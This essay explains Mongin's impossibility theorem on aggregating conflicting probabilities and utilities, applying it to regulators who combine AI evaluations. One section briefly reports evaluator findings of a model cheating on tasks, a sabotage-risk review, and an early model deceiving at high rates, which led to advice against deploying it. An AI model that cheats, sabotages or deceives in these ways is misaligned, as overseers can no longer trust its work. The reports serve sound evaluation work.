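# Unanimity under disagreeing beliefs: Mongin's impossibility results and the combining of conflicting AI evaluations and forecasts

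## Parties, probabilities, values and the demand for unanimity

The Pareto principle is a rule for combining several people's judgements into one. If everyone prefers one option to another, whoever combines their judgements must prefer it too. Welfare economists and social choice theorists build on this principle, but it causes trouble when people disagree about both the facts and what they want, because two people can then prefer the same option for opposite reasons. In 1995, the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin proved that, under such disagreement, someone who combines judgements using a single set of probabilities and a single set of values cannot in general obey the principle without copying one of the people involved.

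The problem arises in practice in AI governance, where developers, auditors, government institutes and forecasters publish judgements about the same AI systems, and a regulator or company board has to combine them into one. Here, a party is anyone whose judgement is being combined, and the observer is the person or body that does the combining. The term "observer" comes from Mongin (2015), *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, where the "social observer" may be a policy-maker or simply someone passing moral judgement.

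### Acts, probabilities and utilities

Decision theorists describe a choice under uncertainty in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is one way the world might turn out, and the parties do not know which state is true. A consequence is what follows for the parties in a given state. An act is an option, described by its consequence in each state.

For example, two AI developers, A and B, can either race each other to build a more powerful system or pause together. There are two states, one in which A would win a race and one in which B would. The act of racing has the consequence "A leads" in the first state and "B leads" in the second. The act of pausing has the consequence "joint pause" in both.

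A utility is a number for how much a party values a consequence. Suppose that each developer gives its own lead a utility of 1, the pause 0 and the rival's lead −5. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, but the relative spacing of the values is not. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain how to work out this spacing from a party's attitude to gambles. The pause lies five-sixths of the way from −5 to 1, so a developer with these values is indifferent between a certain pause and a gamble with a five-in-six chance of leading and a one-in-six chance that the rival leads. It prefers the gamble if the chance of leading is any higher.

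Subjective expected utility puts the two ingredients together. For each state, multiply the party's own probability for that state by its utility for the consequence there, then add up the products. If each developer is 85% sure that it will win, racing is worth

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.85 − 0.75 = +0.10

to each of them, against 0 for the pause. Both prefer to race.

The developers are hypothetical, but their numbers come from a duel example in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004). Two gentlemen agree to fight, though either could back down. If they fight, one will die. Each man assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win.

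The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard defence of attributing probabilities and utilities to a party in 1954. As Mongin and Pivato summarise it in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Savage stated seven axioms for preferences between acts and showed that anyone who satisfies them ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique probability distribution and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. A developer that satisfies the axioms therefore chooses as if it had a probability distribution, even if it has never written one down. Because these probabilities are derived from each party's own preferences, Savage's theory does not require two parties' probabilities to agree.

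### What an AI assessor hands over

Stephen Casper and colleagues counted 1,120 distinct findings about the most advanced AI models in 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 (*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Belfer Center, November 2026). Before combining such findings, an observer has to know whether each is a measurement, a probability or a recommendation.

A measurement is a result on a test. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the agent's results on more than a hundred software tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5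 to 40 hours, when it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures. The estimate rose above 270 hours when METR counted them as successes. The gap comes from the scoring rule, so two readers who quote different figures can find out why by comparing the rules. Neither figure is a probability of harm, and estimating the chance of a disaster from hours on software tasks requires further beliefs that the measurement does not provide.

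A probability is such a belief, even when it isn't stated as a number. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's published report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic outcomes substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". The word "negligible" slightly reflects the assessor's values, since whether a risk can be neglected depends on what is at stake. A figure would have avoided that. METR kept this verdict separate from its recommendations, which included a deeper investigation of whether the model can tell when it is being tested.

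A recommendation depends on both probabilities and utilities. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. In a passage from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) that *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* reproduces, Apollo judged this version not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm through scheming. It still advised Anthropic not to deploy the model, internally or externally, because the model deceived at such high rates when deception was useful to it. Someone could accept all of Apollo's findings and still reject its advice, because they care less about deception that falls short of catastrophe or more about the benefits of release.

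Suppose two auditors both put the chance of serious harm from a release at 2%, and both value a harmless release at 1 and no release at 0. The first gives serious harm a utility of −100, so the release is worth 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, and advises against it. The second gives the harm −20, gets 0.98 − 0.40 = +0.58, and advises in favour. They disagree about how bad the harm would be, and have no factual dispute to settle. People can also make the same recommendation while disagreeing about the facts, which is harder to notice. The two developers in the race would both recommend "race", and an observer who saw only their recommendations could not tell that each expects the other to lose.

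### Versions of the Pareto principle

The principle comes in several strengths. Pareto indifference requires the observer to be indifferent between two acts whenever all parties are. The weak Pareto principle requires the observer to strictly prefer one act to another whenever every party does. Strict Pareto requires the observer to prefer the first act whenever at least one party prefers it and no party prefers the second. The strong Pareto principle combines Pareto indifference with strict Pareto.

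Strong Pareto implies weak Pareto, because a preference that everybody holds is also one that nobody opposes. Pareto indifference alone does not imply weak Pareto. If there is only one party, for example, an observer who reverses its ranking of acts respects all of its indifferences and none of its preferences. In the race, both developers strictly prefer racing, so weak Pareto is enough to require the observer to prefer it too. The unqualified term "the Pareto principle" usually means weak Pareto, which is called the full Pareto principle when it applies whatever the parties believe.

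### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the principle much of its importance. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered parties who face lotteries, that is, options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Suppose that each party ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the observer does so as well, and that Pareto indifference holds. Then the observer's utility function W must be a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions,

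W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where the a's are weights and b is a constant. From indifference alone the weights may have any sign, as the contrary observer above would lead one to expect. With strict Pareto added, as Mongin and Pivato note, one can choose them all positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the sum from an example with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. On a scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana, Ann's utility for an apple is *a* and Bob's for a strawberry is *s*. The observer's scale assigns 0 to coconuts for both and 1 to bananas for both. Two lotteries depend on the toss of a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both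 lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent, so the observer must be too. Because the observer ranks lotteries by expected utility, the value of "apple and strawberry" must equal the value of "apple and coconut" plus the value of "coconut and strawberry".

We can now tie each piece to one person's utilities. When Bob gets a coconut regardless, only Ann has anything at stake, so the observer's preferences must follow hers. The observer's utility for "apple and coconut" is therefore *a* times a weight *w*, where *w* is the observer's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. The same reasoning for Bob gives *s* times a weight *v*. The observer's utility for "apple and strawberry" is *wa* + *vs*.

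The theorem requires the observer's values to be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights, which need not be equal. The weights also depend on the units of utility. If Ann's utilities are multiplied by ten, her weight must be divided by ten to keep the observer's ranking the same. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors have supplied several sound ones. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that an observer who departs only slightly from the Pareto principle must still use something close to a weighted sum.

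The derivation also depends on shared probabilities, because it uses Bob's indifference between a strawberry on heads and a strawberry on tails. If Bob thinks the coin lands heads nine times in ten, he prefers the lottery that gives him the strawberry on heads, the parties are no longer unanimous, and Pareto indifference gives the observer no equation. Harsanyi's lotteries rule this out because, as Gilboa and colleagues point out, people who face the same lotteries already agree on the probabilities. The algebra depends on the same agreement. If A and B share a probability *q* for a state, that state adds *q*a₁U₁ + *q*a₂U₂ to the weighted sum of their expected utilities, and the observer can factor out *q* and use it as the probability of the state. If A's probability is 0.85 and B's is 0.15, the state adds 0.85a₁U₁ + 0.15a₂U₂, and there is no shared probability to factor out. Mongin's impossibility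 theorem describes what happens to Harsanyi's result when this factoring fails.

### The race as the observer sees it

In the example of the two developers, the observer's most obvious method is to average their probabilities, average their utilities, and calculate expected utility from the averages. This requires the developers' utilities to be on a common scale, which we stipulate in the example.

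| | If A would lead | If B would lead | Expected utility of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability | 0.85 | 0.15 | |
| A's utility | 1 | −5 | +0.10 |
| B's probability | 0.15 | 0.85 | |
| B's utility | −5 | 1 | +0.10 |
| Observer's probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Observer's utility | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The pause is worth 0 to everybody. Both developers prefer the race, but the observer, who only took averages, prefers the pause and so violates the weak Pareto principle.

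The developers agree only because their beliefs conflict. Racing has positive expected utility for each developer only when it puts its own probability of leading above five-sixths. The two probabilities of leading must sum to one, so no single probability distribution can put both above five-sixths. If the developers shared the same beliefs, at least one of them would want the pause, whatever those beliefs were. Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues deny that it gives society a reason to endorse the duel, though they stop short of saying that the duel should not take place.

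They also trace the pattern to a case much closer to AI assessment. In a 1968 textbook on decision analysis, Howard Raiffa considered a decision-maker who consults several experts about how likely various scenarios are and how desirable the outcomes would be. He noted that all the experts may prefer one option while their average probabilities and average utilities together favour another, and he thought the decision-maker should follow the averages.

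This result hardly depends on the equal weights. With equal weights the race has a utility of −2 in both states, so the observer would reject it whatever the probabilities. If A's utilities instead get a weight *w* and B's get 1 − *w*, the race is worth 6*w* − 5 if A would lead and 1 − 6*w* if B would. Both figures are negative whenever *w* lies between one-sixth and five-sixths. Outside that range the observer's probabilities matter, but they do not help much. Suppose the observer's probability that A would lead lies between B's 0.15 and A's 0.85. Even at 0.85, the figure most favourable to A, racing is better than the pause only if *w* exceeds 41/42, or about 98%. By symmetry the same holds for B. An observer whose probabilities stay within the developers' range can therefore agree with both that racing is better only by adopting one developer's values almost entirely, along with probabilities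 very close to that developer's.

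## Mongin's impossibility theorem, step by step

Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* introduces the problem with an insurer that asks a panel of experts which version of a new policy, if any, to sell. The insurer does not know how to elicit the experts' probabilities, so it asks them only to rank the possible versions, then tries to combine their rankings into one of its own.

Two demands on the insurer's ranking look reasonable. It should match any preference that all the experts share, and it should be as coherent as theirs. Each expert ranks the versions by subjective expected utility, so the insurer's ranking should also follow from some probability distribution and some utility function. Economists call anyone whose choices fit this formula Bayesian.

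In the race between the two developers, the averaging observer was coherent but violated unanimity. Averaging is only one method, though, and the insurer might hope that another would satisfy both demands.

### The forerunners

That hope was already in doubt after Raiffa's 1968 textbook. In *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, Metschl gives a modified version of Raiffa's panel in which two experts, Alice and Bob, compare options x and y.

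| | Alice, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 1 | Bob, state 2 | Average, state 1 | Average, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Utility of x | 10 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Utility of y | 1 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Alice's expected utility is 4.4 for x and 5.0 for y. Bob's is 4.1 for x and 6.9 for y. Both prefer y, yet the averages give 6 to x and 4.45 to y. Unlike the two developers in the race, Alice and Bob don't have mirror-image opinions, so the reversal doesn't depend on that symmetry.

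Raiffa's discussion prompted the first general theorem, according to Mongin and Pivato. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, assumed that a group forms its beliefs from its members' beliefs alone and its values from its members' values alone. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief its members share, and that its decisions are always Pareto optimal. They proved that the group's beliefs must then be those of a single member. A critic could still attribute this result to the separation of beliefs from values. It would be odd for a group to let its probabilities depend on what its members want, but it is logically possible, and perhaps a procedure that did so could respect unanimity.

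Other early results were narrower. The economists Starr (1973) and Hammond (1981) came close to the theorem in welfare economics, but both assumed, as Mongin and Pivato explain, that consequences are bundles of goods and that utility rises smoothly as people consume more. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989) established a version for two people. Mongin's 1995 theorem covers any number of parties and makes no assumption about goods. It also drops Hylland and Zeckhauser's separation of beliefs from values. The observer must have one probability distribution and one utility function, but may arrive at them by any route.

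### What the theorem states

Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) uses Savage's axioms. The theorem assumes that two parties and the observer all satisfy these axioms, that the observer obeys the strong Pareto principle, and that the parties agree on the ranking of at least one pair of acts. In Mongin and Pivato's version, it follows that if the parties have different utility functions, they must have the same probabilities. Utility functions that differ only in their zero and unit count as the same. If the parties differ in both probabilities and utility functions, the observer therefore has no permissible ranking.

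Savage's axioms are inconvenient because they require an infinite set of states that can be divided as finely as one likes. Mongin later proved the theorem again in a simpler framework, which the statistician Frank Anscombe and the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. It has a finite number of states, and its consequences are lotteries with known odds. In the race, one such consequence would be a five-in-six chance that A leads and a one-in-six chance that B does. The parties accept the odds inside a lottery, as they would those of a roulette wheel, and disagree only about which state is true.

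With more than two parties, the theorem requires a stronger kind of diversity than just assuming that the parties differ. The requirement for probabilities is different from the one for utilities.

The parties' probabilities are *linearly independent* if nobody's distribution can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of the others'. For example, if one auditor's distribution is exactly midway between those of two colleagues, the three are dependent. Independence requires at least as many states as parties. If three auditors disagree only about whether one event will happen, there are only two states, so their probabilities are always dependent.

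The parties' utilities are *affinely independent* if nobody's utility function is a linear combination of the others' plus a constant. The constant is included because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. In terms of preferences, Mongin restates the condition as requiring that for each party there are two lotteries that this party ranks strictly and between which everyone else is indifferent. The developers meet this condition. B much prefers the pause to a lottery with a five-in-six chance that A leads, while A is indifferent between the two. This is the pair for B, and swapping the names gives the pair for A.

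For two parties, the probabilities are independent whenever they differ, and the utilities are independent unless one is a rescaled copy of the other, possibly with its sign reversed.

Mongin calls a party a probability dictator if the observer's probabilities are the same as that party's, and a utility dictator if the observer's utilities are the same as that party's. An overall dictator is both.

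| Condition on the observer | If the parties' probabilities are independent | If the parties' utilities are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | The observer copies one party's utilities, or reverses them | The observer copies one party's probabilities |
| Weak Pareto | The observer copies one party's utilities | The observer copies one party's probabilities |
| Strong Pareto | Impossible, unless all the parties' utilities are the same or exact opposites | Impossible, unless all the parties' probabilities are the same |

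When both kinds of independence hold, an observer who obeys weak Pareto must take both its probabilities and its utilities from the same party.

### The proof

Party i assigns probability pᵢ(s) to state s and utility uᵢ(R) to consequence R, and its expected utility for an act f is Uᵢ(f). The observer's p₀, u₀ and U₀ are defined in the same way. We assume for now that the observer obeys Pareto indifference.

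**The observer's expected utility is a weighted sum.** Because consequences are lotteries, acts can be mixed. An equal mixture of f and g gives, in each state, an even chance of f's consequence and of g's. Everybody accepts those odds, so everybody values the mixture at the average of what they think f and g are worth. Pareto indifference means that two acts with the same value for every party have the same value for the observer, so the observer's valuation depends only on the numbers U₁, …, Uₙ. When those numbers average, the observer's valuation averages too. The only functions that behave this way are weighted sums plus a constant:

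U₀ = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

This is Harsanyi's theorem with acts in place of lotteries. In the example with Ann and Bob's fruit, the argument was blocked because they disagreed about the coin. Here it goes through even if people disagree about the states, because the mixing uses only odds that everyone shares. Savage's setting has no ready-made odds, and Mongin reports that he had to derive the same equation there through a special construction based on Savage's axiom about dividing events. After that, the algebra is similar in the two settings.

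Even if the parties disagree about everything, the observer's U₀ can still be a weighted sum. The problem arises when U₀ must also be the expected utility of a single probability p₀ and a single utility function u₀.

**Acts that differ from a baseline in one state.** Choose any consequence as a baseline, such as the joint pause, and set everyone's utility for it to zero. This makes the constant b zero as well. Now take an act whose consequence is R in state s and the baseline in every other state. Its expected utility for party i is just pᵢ(s)uᵢ(R), so the weighted sum becomes

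p₀(s)u₀(R) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(R) + … + aₙpₙ(s)uₙ(R).

**Constant acts.** An act with the consequence R in every state is worth uᵢ(R) to party i, whatever its probabilities, because they sum to one. For these acts the weighted sum becomes

u₀(R) = a₁u₁(R) + … + aₙuₙ(R).

The observer's values must therefore be a weighted sum of the parties' values, with the same weights as before.

**The two requirements collide.** Multiply the equation for constant acts by p₀(s) and subtract the equation for acts that differ in one state. The left-hand sides cancel, which leaves

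a₁[p₀(s) − p₁(s)]u₁(R) + … + aₙ[p₀(s) − pₙ(s)]uₙ(R) = 0

for every state s and every consequence R. Hold the state fixed and let R vary. The equation then describes a combination of the parties' utility functions that is zero everywhere. If the utilities are independent, this can happen only when every coefficient is zero:

aᵢ[p₀(s) − pᵢ(s)] = 0 for every party i and every state s.

So each party either has zero weight or has exactly the observer's probabilities. The weights cannot all be zero, because the observer would then be indifferent between all acts, which Savage's axioms and Anscombe and Aumann's both exclude. At least one party is therefore a probability dictator. If no two parties have the same probabilities, only one of them can have a non-zero weight, and the observer ranks all acts either as that party does or in the reverse order.

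*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1993), a working paper that preceded the 1995 article, describes the constraint on the observer as "overdetermined". This summarizes the algebra well, because the observer's values must be a combination of the parties' values, its probabilities must be a combination of the parties' probabilities, and both combinations must use the same weights.

**Independent probabilities.** The result for utilities uses the equation for acts that differ in one state. Pick a consequence to which the observer assigns a non-zero utility and divide the equation by that utility. The observer's distribution p₀ turns out to be a combination of the parties' distributions, with some coefficients c₁, …, cₙ. If the parties' distributions are independent, only one set of coefficients can produce p₀, so every other consequence must lead to the same c's. This requires

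cᵢu₀(R) = aᵢuᵢ(R) for every party i and every consequence R.

Any party with a non-zero weight therefore has the observer's utilities, up to scale and possibly sign.

**Weak Pareto.** The proof began from Pareto indifference. In this framework, weak Pareto implies Pareto indifference, provided that there is one pair of acts, g⁺ and g⁻, such that everyone prefers g⁺ to g⁻. Suppose that all parties are indifferent between f and g. If we mix a small chance of g⁺ into f and the same chance of g⁻ into g, everyone strictly prefers the mixture with f, so by weak Pareto the observer must too. As that chance shrinks to zero, it follows that the observer must find f at least as good as g. Swapping f and g in the argument shows that the observer must also find g at least as good as f, so it is indifferent between them.

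Independent utilities guarantee that such a pair exists, which Mongin calls a "rather curious consequence" of assuming diversity. Each party has two lotteries that it ranks strictly while the others are indifferent between them. Everybody therefore prefers an equal-chance mixture of all the preferred lotteries to an equal-chance mixture of the rejected ones. Weak Pareto also rules out negative weights, so an observer who reverses one party's ranking no longer qualifies.

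**Strong Pareto** requires every weight to be positive. With independent utilities, every party must then share the observer's probabilities, so the parties must all agree with each other. If they disagree, even an observer who copies one party violates Strong Pareto. Suppose the observer copies A in the race. A is indifferent between the pause and the lottery with a five-in-six chance that A leads, but B prefers the pause because the lottery is worth −4 to B. Strong Pareto therefore requires the observer to prefer the pause, but an observer who copies A is indifferent.

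### The race, worked through

In the theorem's two-party case, if the parties have different probabilities and neither's utility function is a rescaled or inverted copy of the other's, then an observer obeys weak Pareto if and only if it copies both the probabilities and the utility function of one party. Under the same conditions, no observer obeys strong Pareto.

The two developers fit this description. Suppose the observer gives weight x to A's expected utility and weight y to B's, and assigns probability p to the event that A would win a race. The acts below all keep the joint pause in place if B would win, so they differ only if A would win.

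If such an act puts A in the lead, it is worth 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 to A and 0.15 × (−5) = −0.75 to B. The observer's utility for "A leads" is x − 5y, by the equation for constant acts. So

p(x − 5y) = 0.85x − 0.75y.

If the act instead puts B in the lead, perhaps because A stands aside from a race it would have won, it is worth −4.25 to A and 0.15 to B. So

p(−5x + y) = −4.25x + 0.15y.

With equal weights, x = y = 1, the equation for A's lead becomes −4p = 0.10, so p is −2.5%. The equation for B's lead becomes −4p = −4.10, so p is 102.5%. The two values of p differ, and neither is a probability.

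Other weights do no better. Rearranged, the equations are

x(p − 0.85) = 5y(p − 0.15) and y(p − 0.15) = 5x(p − 0.85).

Substituting one equation into the other shows that x(p − 0.85) equals 25 times itself, so it must be zero, and then y(p − 0.15) must be zero as well. Since p cannot be both 0.85 and 0.15, one of the weights must be zero. The observer must therefore adopt either A's probabilities and values or B's probabilities and values.

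An observer who considers only racing and pausing is slightly less constrained than this. It can agree with both developers that racing is better if it has A's probabilities and gives A's values a weight of 99%. But it will then go against a preference they share between two other acts. The lottery L gives A a five-in-six chance of leading. The first act leads to L if A would win the race and to the pause if B would. The second does the reverse. L is worth 0 to A, so A is indifferent between the acts. L is worth −4 to B, who thinks A is unlikely to win, so B values the first act at −0.6 and the second at −3.4. The observer values L at 1% of −4, or −0.04, and thinks A is likely to win. It values the first act at −0.034 and the second at −0.006, so it prefers the second. If A's chance of leading in the first act's lottery rises by a tenth of a percentage point, A strictly prefers the first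 act, as B does, but the observer still prefers the second.

These acts look contrived, but the theorem depends on them. It assumes that the parties and the observer can rank every assignment of consequences to states, including ones that nobody will ever be offered. Mongin and Pivato note that the proofs need a rich domain of this kind. A regulator choosing among three options might never face a pair of acts on which its ranking fails. The ranking would still fail in principle, and the regulator would have no simple way of knowing whether it would fail on the next decision.

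### What each assumption contributes

If all the parties have the same probabilities, the conflict disappears. The observer adopts those probabilities, every bracket p₀(s) − pᵢ(s) is zero, and Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities still works with any weights. The conflict also disappears if all the parties have the same utilities. The observer then adopts those utilities, and its probabilities become a weighted average of the parties' probabilities. Mongin and Pivato treat these as two limiting cases of a single analysis.

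Exactly opposed values give an exception even with two parties. If each developer in the race gives its own lead a utility of 1 and the rival's lead −1, B's utilities are the negatives of A's, so the two functions are no longer independent. An observer with a weight of 1 for A and 0.1 for B satisfies strong Pareto without copying A entirely. It has A's values, but its probability that A would win is (0.85 − 0.1 × 0.15)/0.9, or about 93%, higher than A's own 85%. Giving B some weight has moved the observer's beliefs further from B's, so the result is consistent but hardly a compromise.

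Mongin found that, with three or more parties, non-trivial solutions may exist when affine independence fails, and he credits Goodman with an earlier example from 1988. The following case illustrates this with parties C, D and E, two states, and three consequences: X, Y and a status quo that everyone values at 0.

| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
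| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 2/9 |
| D | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 8/9 |
| E | 0.8 | −8 | −1 | 1/9 |
| Observer | 0.4 | 4 | 1 | |

The act that leads to X in state 1 and to the status quo in state 2 is worth 0.4 to C, 2.5 to D and −6.4 to E. The weighted sum is 1.6, which equals the observer's value for the act, 0.4 × 4. The two figures also match for Y and for state 2, and therefore for every act. Since all the weights are positive, the observer satisfies strong Pareto, even though its probabilities and values differ from those of every individual.

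The example works because three parties cannot be independent in so small a setting. Two states allow only two independent distributions, and three consequences allow only two independent utility functions. Small changes to the numbers would change the weights but would not rule out such an observer. This gap in the impossibility result matters in practice because people often describe decisions with few states and few consequences.

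However, the observer cannot choose the weights in this solution for reasons of fairness or expertise, because only certain combinations are consistent with a single probability and utility function. If it gave C, D and E equal weight on these scales, for example, no such pair of functions would fit the result. And if the observer described the consequences in more detail, the parties' utilities could well become independent, and the solution would no longer work.

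The remaining assumptions concern the form of rationality. The proof assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state, and the argument changes if utilities can vary by state. Weakening another of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, does not by itself remove the impossibility, though many people suspect that axiom first. It requires that a preference between two acts not depend on the states where they have the same consequences. Mongin and Pivato report several proofs, from 2008 onwards, that the impossibility persists under statewise dominance, a much milder requirement that few decision theorists would want to give up. Under statewise dominance, an act with a better consequence in every state should be preferred.

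### How the result differs from Arrow's

The word "dictator" recalls the best-known impossibility theorem in social choice, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that produce a collective ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings. He required these rules to respect unanimity and to compare any two options using only how individuals rank those two. He showed that under any such rule, one individual's strict preferences prevail, whatever anybody else prefers.

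Mongin's theorem concerns a single fixed set of preferences. It doesn't include an aggregation rule or specify what the observer would do if the parties changed their minds. A dictator here is only a party whose probabilities or utilities coincide with the observer's, and that party need not have any power. For example, an insurer could follow its most experienced expert this year and a different one next year, or study all the reports and happen to arrive at one expert's position. This makes the conclusion sound milder than Arrow's.

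In another respect, Mongin's theorem is harder to escape than Arrow's. One standard response to Arrow is to let the rule use more information, in particular how strongly people prefer one option to another and how one person's gains compare with another's. As Metschl points out, Harsanyi's theorem softened Arrow's result in this way. The same response does not help here, because the parties' utilities already record the relative spacing of their values, and the proof covers any weights the observer might choose. Even if the observer knew exactly how to compare A's losses with B's gains, no mixture of the two parties would satisfy weak Pareto.

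## Why agreement for opposed reasons may not count

Mongin's theorem shows that an observer cannot in general satisfy both coherence and unanimity without copying someone. According to Mongin, most writers keep coherence because they regard it as a requirement of rationality. But it still has to be shown that the observer, and not only the parties, should reason with one probability and one utility function. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997 and published in a journal almost twenty years later, Mongin looked for an objection to the Pareto principle that doesn't depend on showing this. He asked whether people who agree for opposed reasons give anyone else a reason to agree with them.

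### The bridge

Mongin's example is a proposed bridge over a river between two countries, L and T. L is poor but peaceful, with old crafts and farming that does little harm to the environment. T has modernised fast, at the expense of its traditions and its environment. An international organisation will pay for the bridge as soon as the people of L agree. Some of them expect goods, people and techniques from T to flood in, and welcome this because they think the old way of life is backward. The others love the old way of life and expect businesses in T to take no interest in such a small country, so they want the bridge because it will make things a little more convenient without changing much. Everyone in L therefore wants the bridge, but Mongin holds that their agreement gives the organisation no case for funding it.

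His argument has three premises. The observer must have reasons for ranking one option above another. The fact that people prefer an option is not itself such a reason. And the observer may draw its reasons only from the parties' preferences and their reasons for them, without adding considerations of its own. So only the parties' reasons can count, and in L these conflict. One group wants the bridge because it will transform the country, and the other because it won't. The observer would need a principle for choosing between these reasons, which the third premise rules out. It is therefore not obliged to share the groups' preference for the bridge. The argument doesn't depend on anyone being irrational, since Mongin assumes that everyone in L has thought the matter through.

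The claim that bare preferences are not reasons is the easiest to dispute. Mongin argues that someone who prefers reading to exercise hasn't shown that they should read more, let alone that libraries should get more money, and he thinks this doesn't change if everybody has the same taste. He suspects that the Pareto principle gets its appeal from two other ideas, that a people may decide its own affairs and that whatever makes everyone better off is good. But preferring is different from deciding, since voters with strategic motives can unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them like least. It is also different from being better off, since a smoker may prefer to continue even though stopping would be better for them.

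The argument leaves open whether the bridge is a mistake. When unanimity is spurious, Mongin writes, "the observer's deliberative process has no determinate outcome". The observer may still favour the bridge, but it will then have accepted one group's reasons, and the groups' agreement will have contributed nothing.

One could reply that each group's beliefs and values, taken together, support the bridge, so the observer can build it without deciding who is right. However, one group could be right about the facts while the other group's values deserve protection. If T really would swamp L and the old way of life is worth keeping, the bridge is a disaster. In the race between the two developers, this possibility is costly. Racing is worth +0.10 if we use A's probabilities with A's utilities, or B's with B's. With A's probabilities and B's utilities it is worth

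0.85 × (−5) + 0.15 × 1 = −4.10,

and with B's probabilities and A's utilities it is also worth −4.10.

### How easily such agreement arises

Bridges and duels might seem to be special cases, but Mongin gives a general construction. Suppose that party 1 prefers consequence c to consequence d, and party 2 prefers d to c. Suppose also that party 1 thinks an event E more likely than not, and party 2 thinks it less likely than not. One act leads to c if E happens and to d otherwise. Another act does the reverse. For each party, the first act's expected utility exceeds the second's by

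[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(d)].

Both brackets are positive for party 1 and negative for party 2, so the product is positive for each party. Both therefore prefer the first act, although they disagree about which event is likelier and which consequence is better.

In Savage's setting, where states can be divided as finely as one likes, any difference in probabilities is enough for spurious agreement, even if both probabilities are on the same side of 50%. Suppose two auditors put the chance of a serious incident at 10% and 2%, so both think it unlikely. Now add a roulette wheel that they both trust and that has nothing to do with the incident. Let E be the event that the incident happens, or that it doesn't and the ball lands in a marked 46% of the wheel. The first auditor's probability for E is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.46, or 51.4%. The second's is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.46, or 47.1%. These are on opposite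 sides of 50%, so if the auditors also rank one pair of consequences in opposite ways, they will agree spuriously about acts that depend on E. Any marked share between 44.5% and 48.9% would also work, so this one disagreement produces infinitely many cases. Savage's axioms guarantee that suitable events exist even without a wheel.

The construction doesn't show how often real decisions have this form, because nobody would propose most of these acts. But it helps explain the impossibility theorem. Mongin and Pivato observe that any proof of the theorem must apply the Pareto principle to a case of spurious unanimity. So anyone who thinks such cases should not bind the observer has grounds for rejecting a step in the proof, whatever they think about coherence.

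### Facts and values

In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin gave another argument against the full Pareto principle. The usual defence of the principle is that people are sovereign over their own values, aims or tastes, which nobody else is entitled to correct. Mongin replies that such sovereignty makes no sense for judgements of fact, because these are true or false, and logic and evidence can support or refute them. A preference between acts normally depends on both values and judgements of fact, so an observer that has to respect every shared preference between acts has to defer to the parties about both. The observer may even have to accept a probability judgement that the parties share but that their combined evidence refutes. A later section returns to this problem.

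This objection has more force against a panel of experts than against an electorate. The people who vote for a bridge will have to live with it, so the government has some reason to respect their wishes even if their forecasts are poor. The insurer's experts will not bear its losses, and it consults them for what they know, not to satisfy their preferences. Their agreement therefore matters to the insurer only as evidence, and agreement that results from contradictory forecasts is weak evidence. The insurer is also a single decision-maker, and Mongin finds it natural to hold it to the same standard of coherence as the experts, which is harder to insist on for a whole society.

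Raiffa gives the client of such a panel similar advice in his 1968 textbook, in a passage quoted by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse in their chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark. Raiffa would assess utilities and probabilities separately, and break issues down until he found the basic sources of agreement and disagreement. He would adopt the points on which the experts agreed, unless these were "compensating aggregates of disagreements". However, he assumed that he did not have to worry about his organisation's viability or morale. A regulator that depends on the cooperation of developers and auditors might not be able to ignore such concerns.

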